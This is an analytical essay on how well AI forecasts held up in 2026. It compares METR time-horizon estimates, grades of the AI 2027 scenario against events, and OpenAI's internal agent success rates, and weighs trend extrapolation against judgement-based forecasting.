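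In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains why Cotra then thought her forecast was much too conservative. The range around the estimate was too wide for her to take the 12 hours literally, but the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. She no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if METR could still measure it.

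METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to the forecast she abandoned. The comparison is inexact because the figure comes from new, harder tasks, and companies also have stronger unreleased models. Even so, on the best measurement available, a long-run trend adjusted modestly upward was more accurate than a revision prompted by one striking model.

Cotra thought the measure might soon stop making sense, because people can divide most long projects into smaller tasks. If AI managers can divide them well enough, agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. One of her colleagues therefore proposed measuring how long a large team would need, because that time would stop growing where extra people can share the work.

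She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. In November, OpenAI still described people as central to its research.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project regularly compares events with its AI 2027 scenario. In August 2026 it concluded that the world was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an event that the scenario places 15 months after its start would happen after 20 months. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he examined, especially since it described the course of events its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast.

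On some measures, events moved faster than the scenario. It has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its chapter on the automation of coding in early 2026 matched events well. Its account of mid-2026 matched less well, because it has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which had not happened. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how important the public would consider AI.

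The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, and the result depends on which measures it includes and how it averages them. The estimate was about 65% in February, according to a reader's comment on the project's blog. The August grading dropped several older predictions about benchmarks and compute, which may explain some of the change since then.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR is right about how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic, the speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario.

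The project's dates for automated coding moved much more than its grades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about AI speeding up research before that point. The group then moved its dates earlier twice in 2026, in November because of evidence of such a speed-up. A scenario can therefore match revenue and benchmark scores fairly well while its writers remain unsure, by several years, when the event they care about will happen.

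### Real work at the AI companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates the 80% horizon on real work, the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time, at 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and the original AI 2027 scenario is off by more than a factor of 100.

Part of this gap was unsurprising, because METR's own engineers and the outsiders it timed differed roughly tenfold in speed. AI 2027 had also warned that real tasks might differ from METR's. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three to four times, which is equivalent to six or seven months at METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

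Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because a growing gap would mean that the benchmark trend has the wrong slope for real work. Google has published figures for only one period, so the claim depends on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks.

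Fitting METR's equation to these four numbers gives a rough check, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups.

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

This supports Naam. The 80% horizon for October matches his figure, even though he also adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. It also grew far more slowly than the 50% horizon. But the result is fragile, because neither group of tasks had a success rate close to 80%. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and its doubling time would be under eight months. Progress on reliable work would then look moderate rather than very slow.

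The 46% is also an average over very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks launching them, and 25% of tasks writing code to serve models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* adds 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers have learned to delegate the tasks agents do best, the agents have improved less than it appears.

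However, success rates without help can understate how useful the agents are, because people can step in when an agent gets stuck. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents had worked for four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Infobae describes a small poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

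The companies' own capability scores also differ on how much the trend has changed. Anthropic's version of the ECI has risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That is only about a sixth faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the frontier since late 2024. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI published richer data than METR was allowed to, and reached a much more modest conclusion.

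Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR, whose researchers saw internal data and which was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both findings can be true, because inputs also include staff and computing power for experiments. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't say how much each input contributed.

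### Whether judgement has done better

People who forecast AI without extending a trend line have had some successes. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted the dates of 32 milestones, and judged their overall performance "just right".

Forecasts of AI capability based on judgement have more often been too slow than too fast. In Open Philanthropy's study of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The superforecasters in Todd's comparison also underestimated capability progress, as did the researchers who expected AI to take until the 2050s to solve a famous maths problem. Even people close to the evidence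 were too cautious about 2026. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% that year.

Few of these forecasters ignored trends, so the comparison isn't clean. Todd, for example, used trends, and his main mistake was discounting the most recent one. On benchmarks and time horizons, the evidence favours starting from a trend line and adjusting it modestly, as Cotra did in January. Judgement has worked better on slow-moving quantities such as GDP and employment, where forecasters correctly expected that more capable models would not have large effects straight away.

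Neither approach has a record on AGI itself, but Anthropic's closely related prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define the prediction precisely enough to check, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. In Todd's comparison, company leaders did fairly well at predicting the pace of progress. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by the spring, they will have been wrong about its arrival despite being roughly right about the trend.
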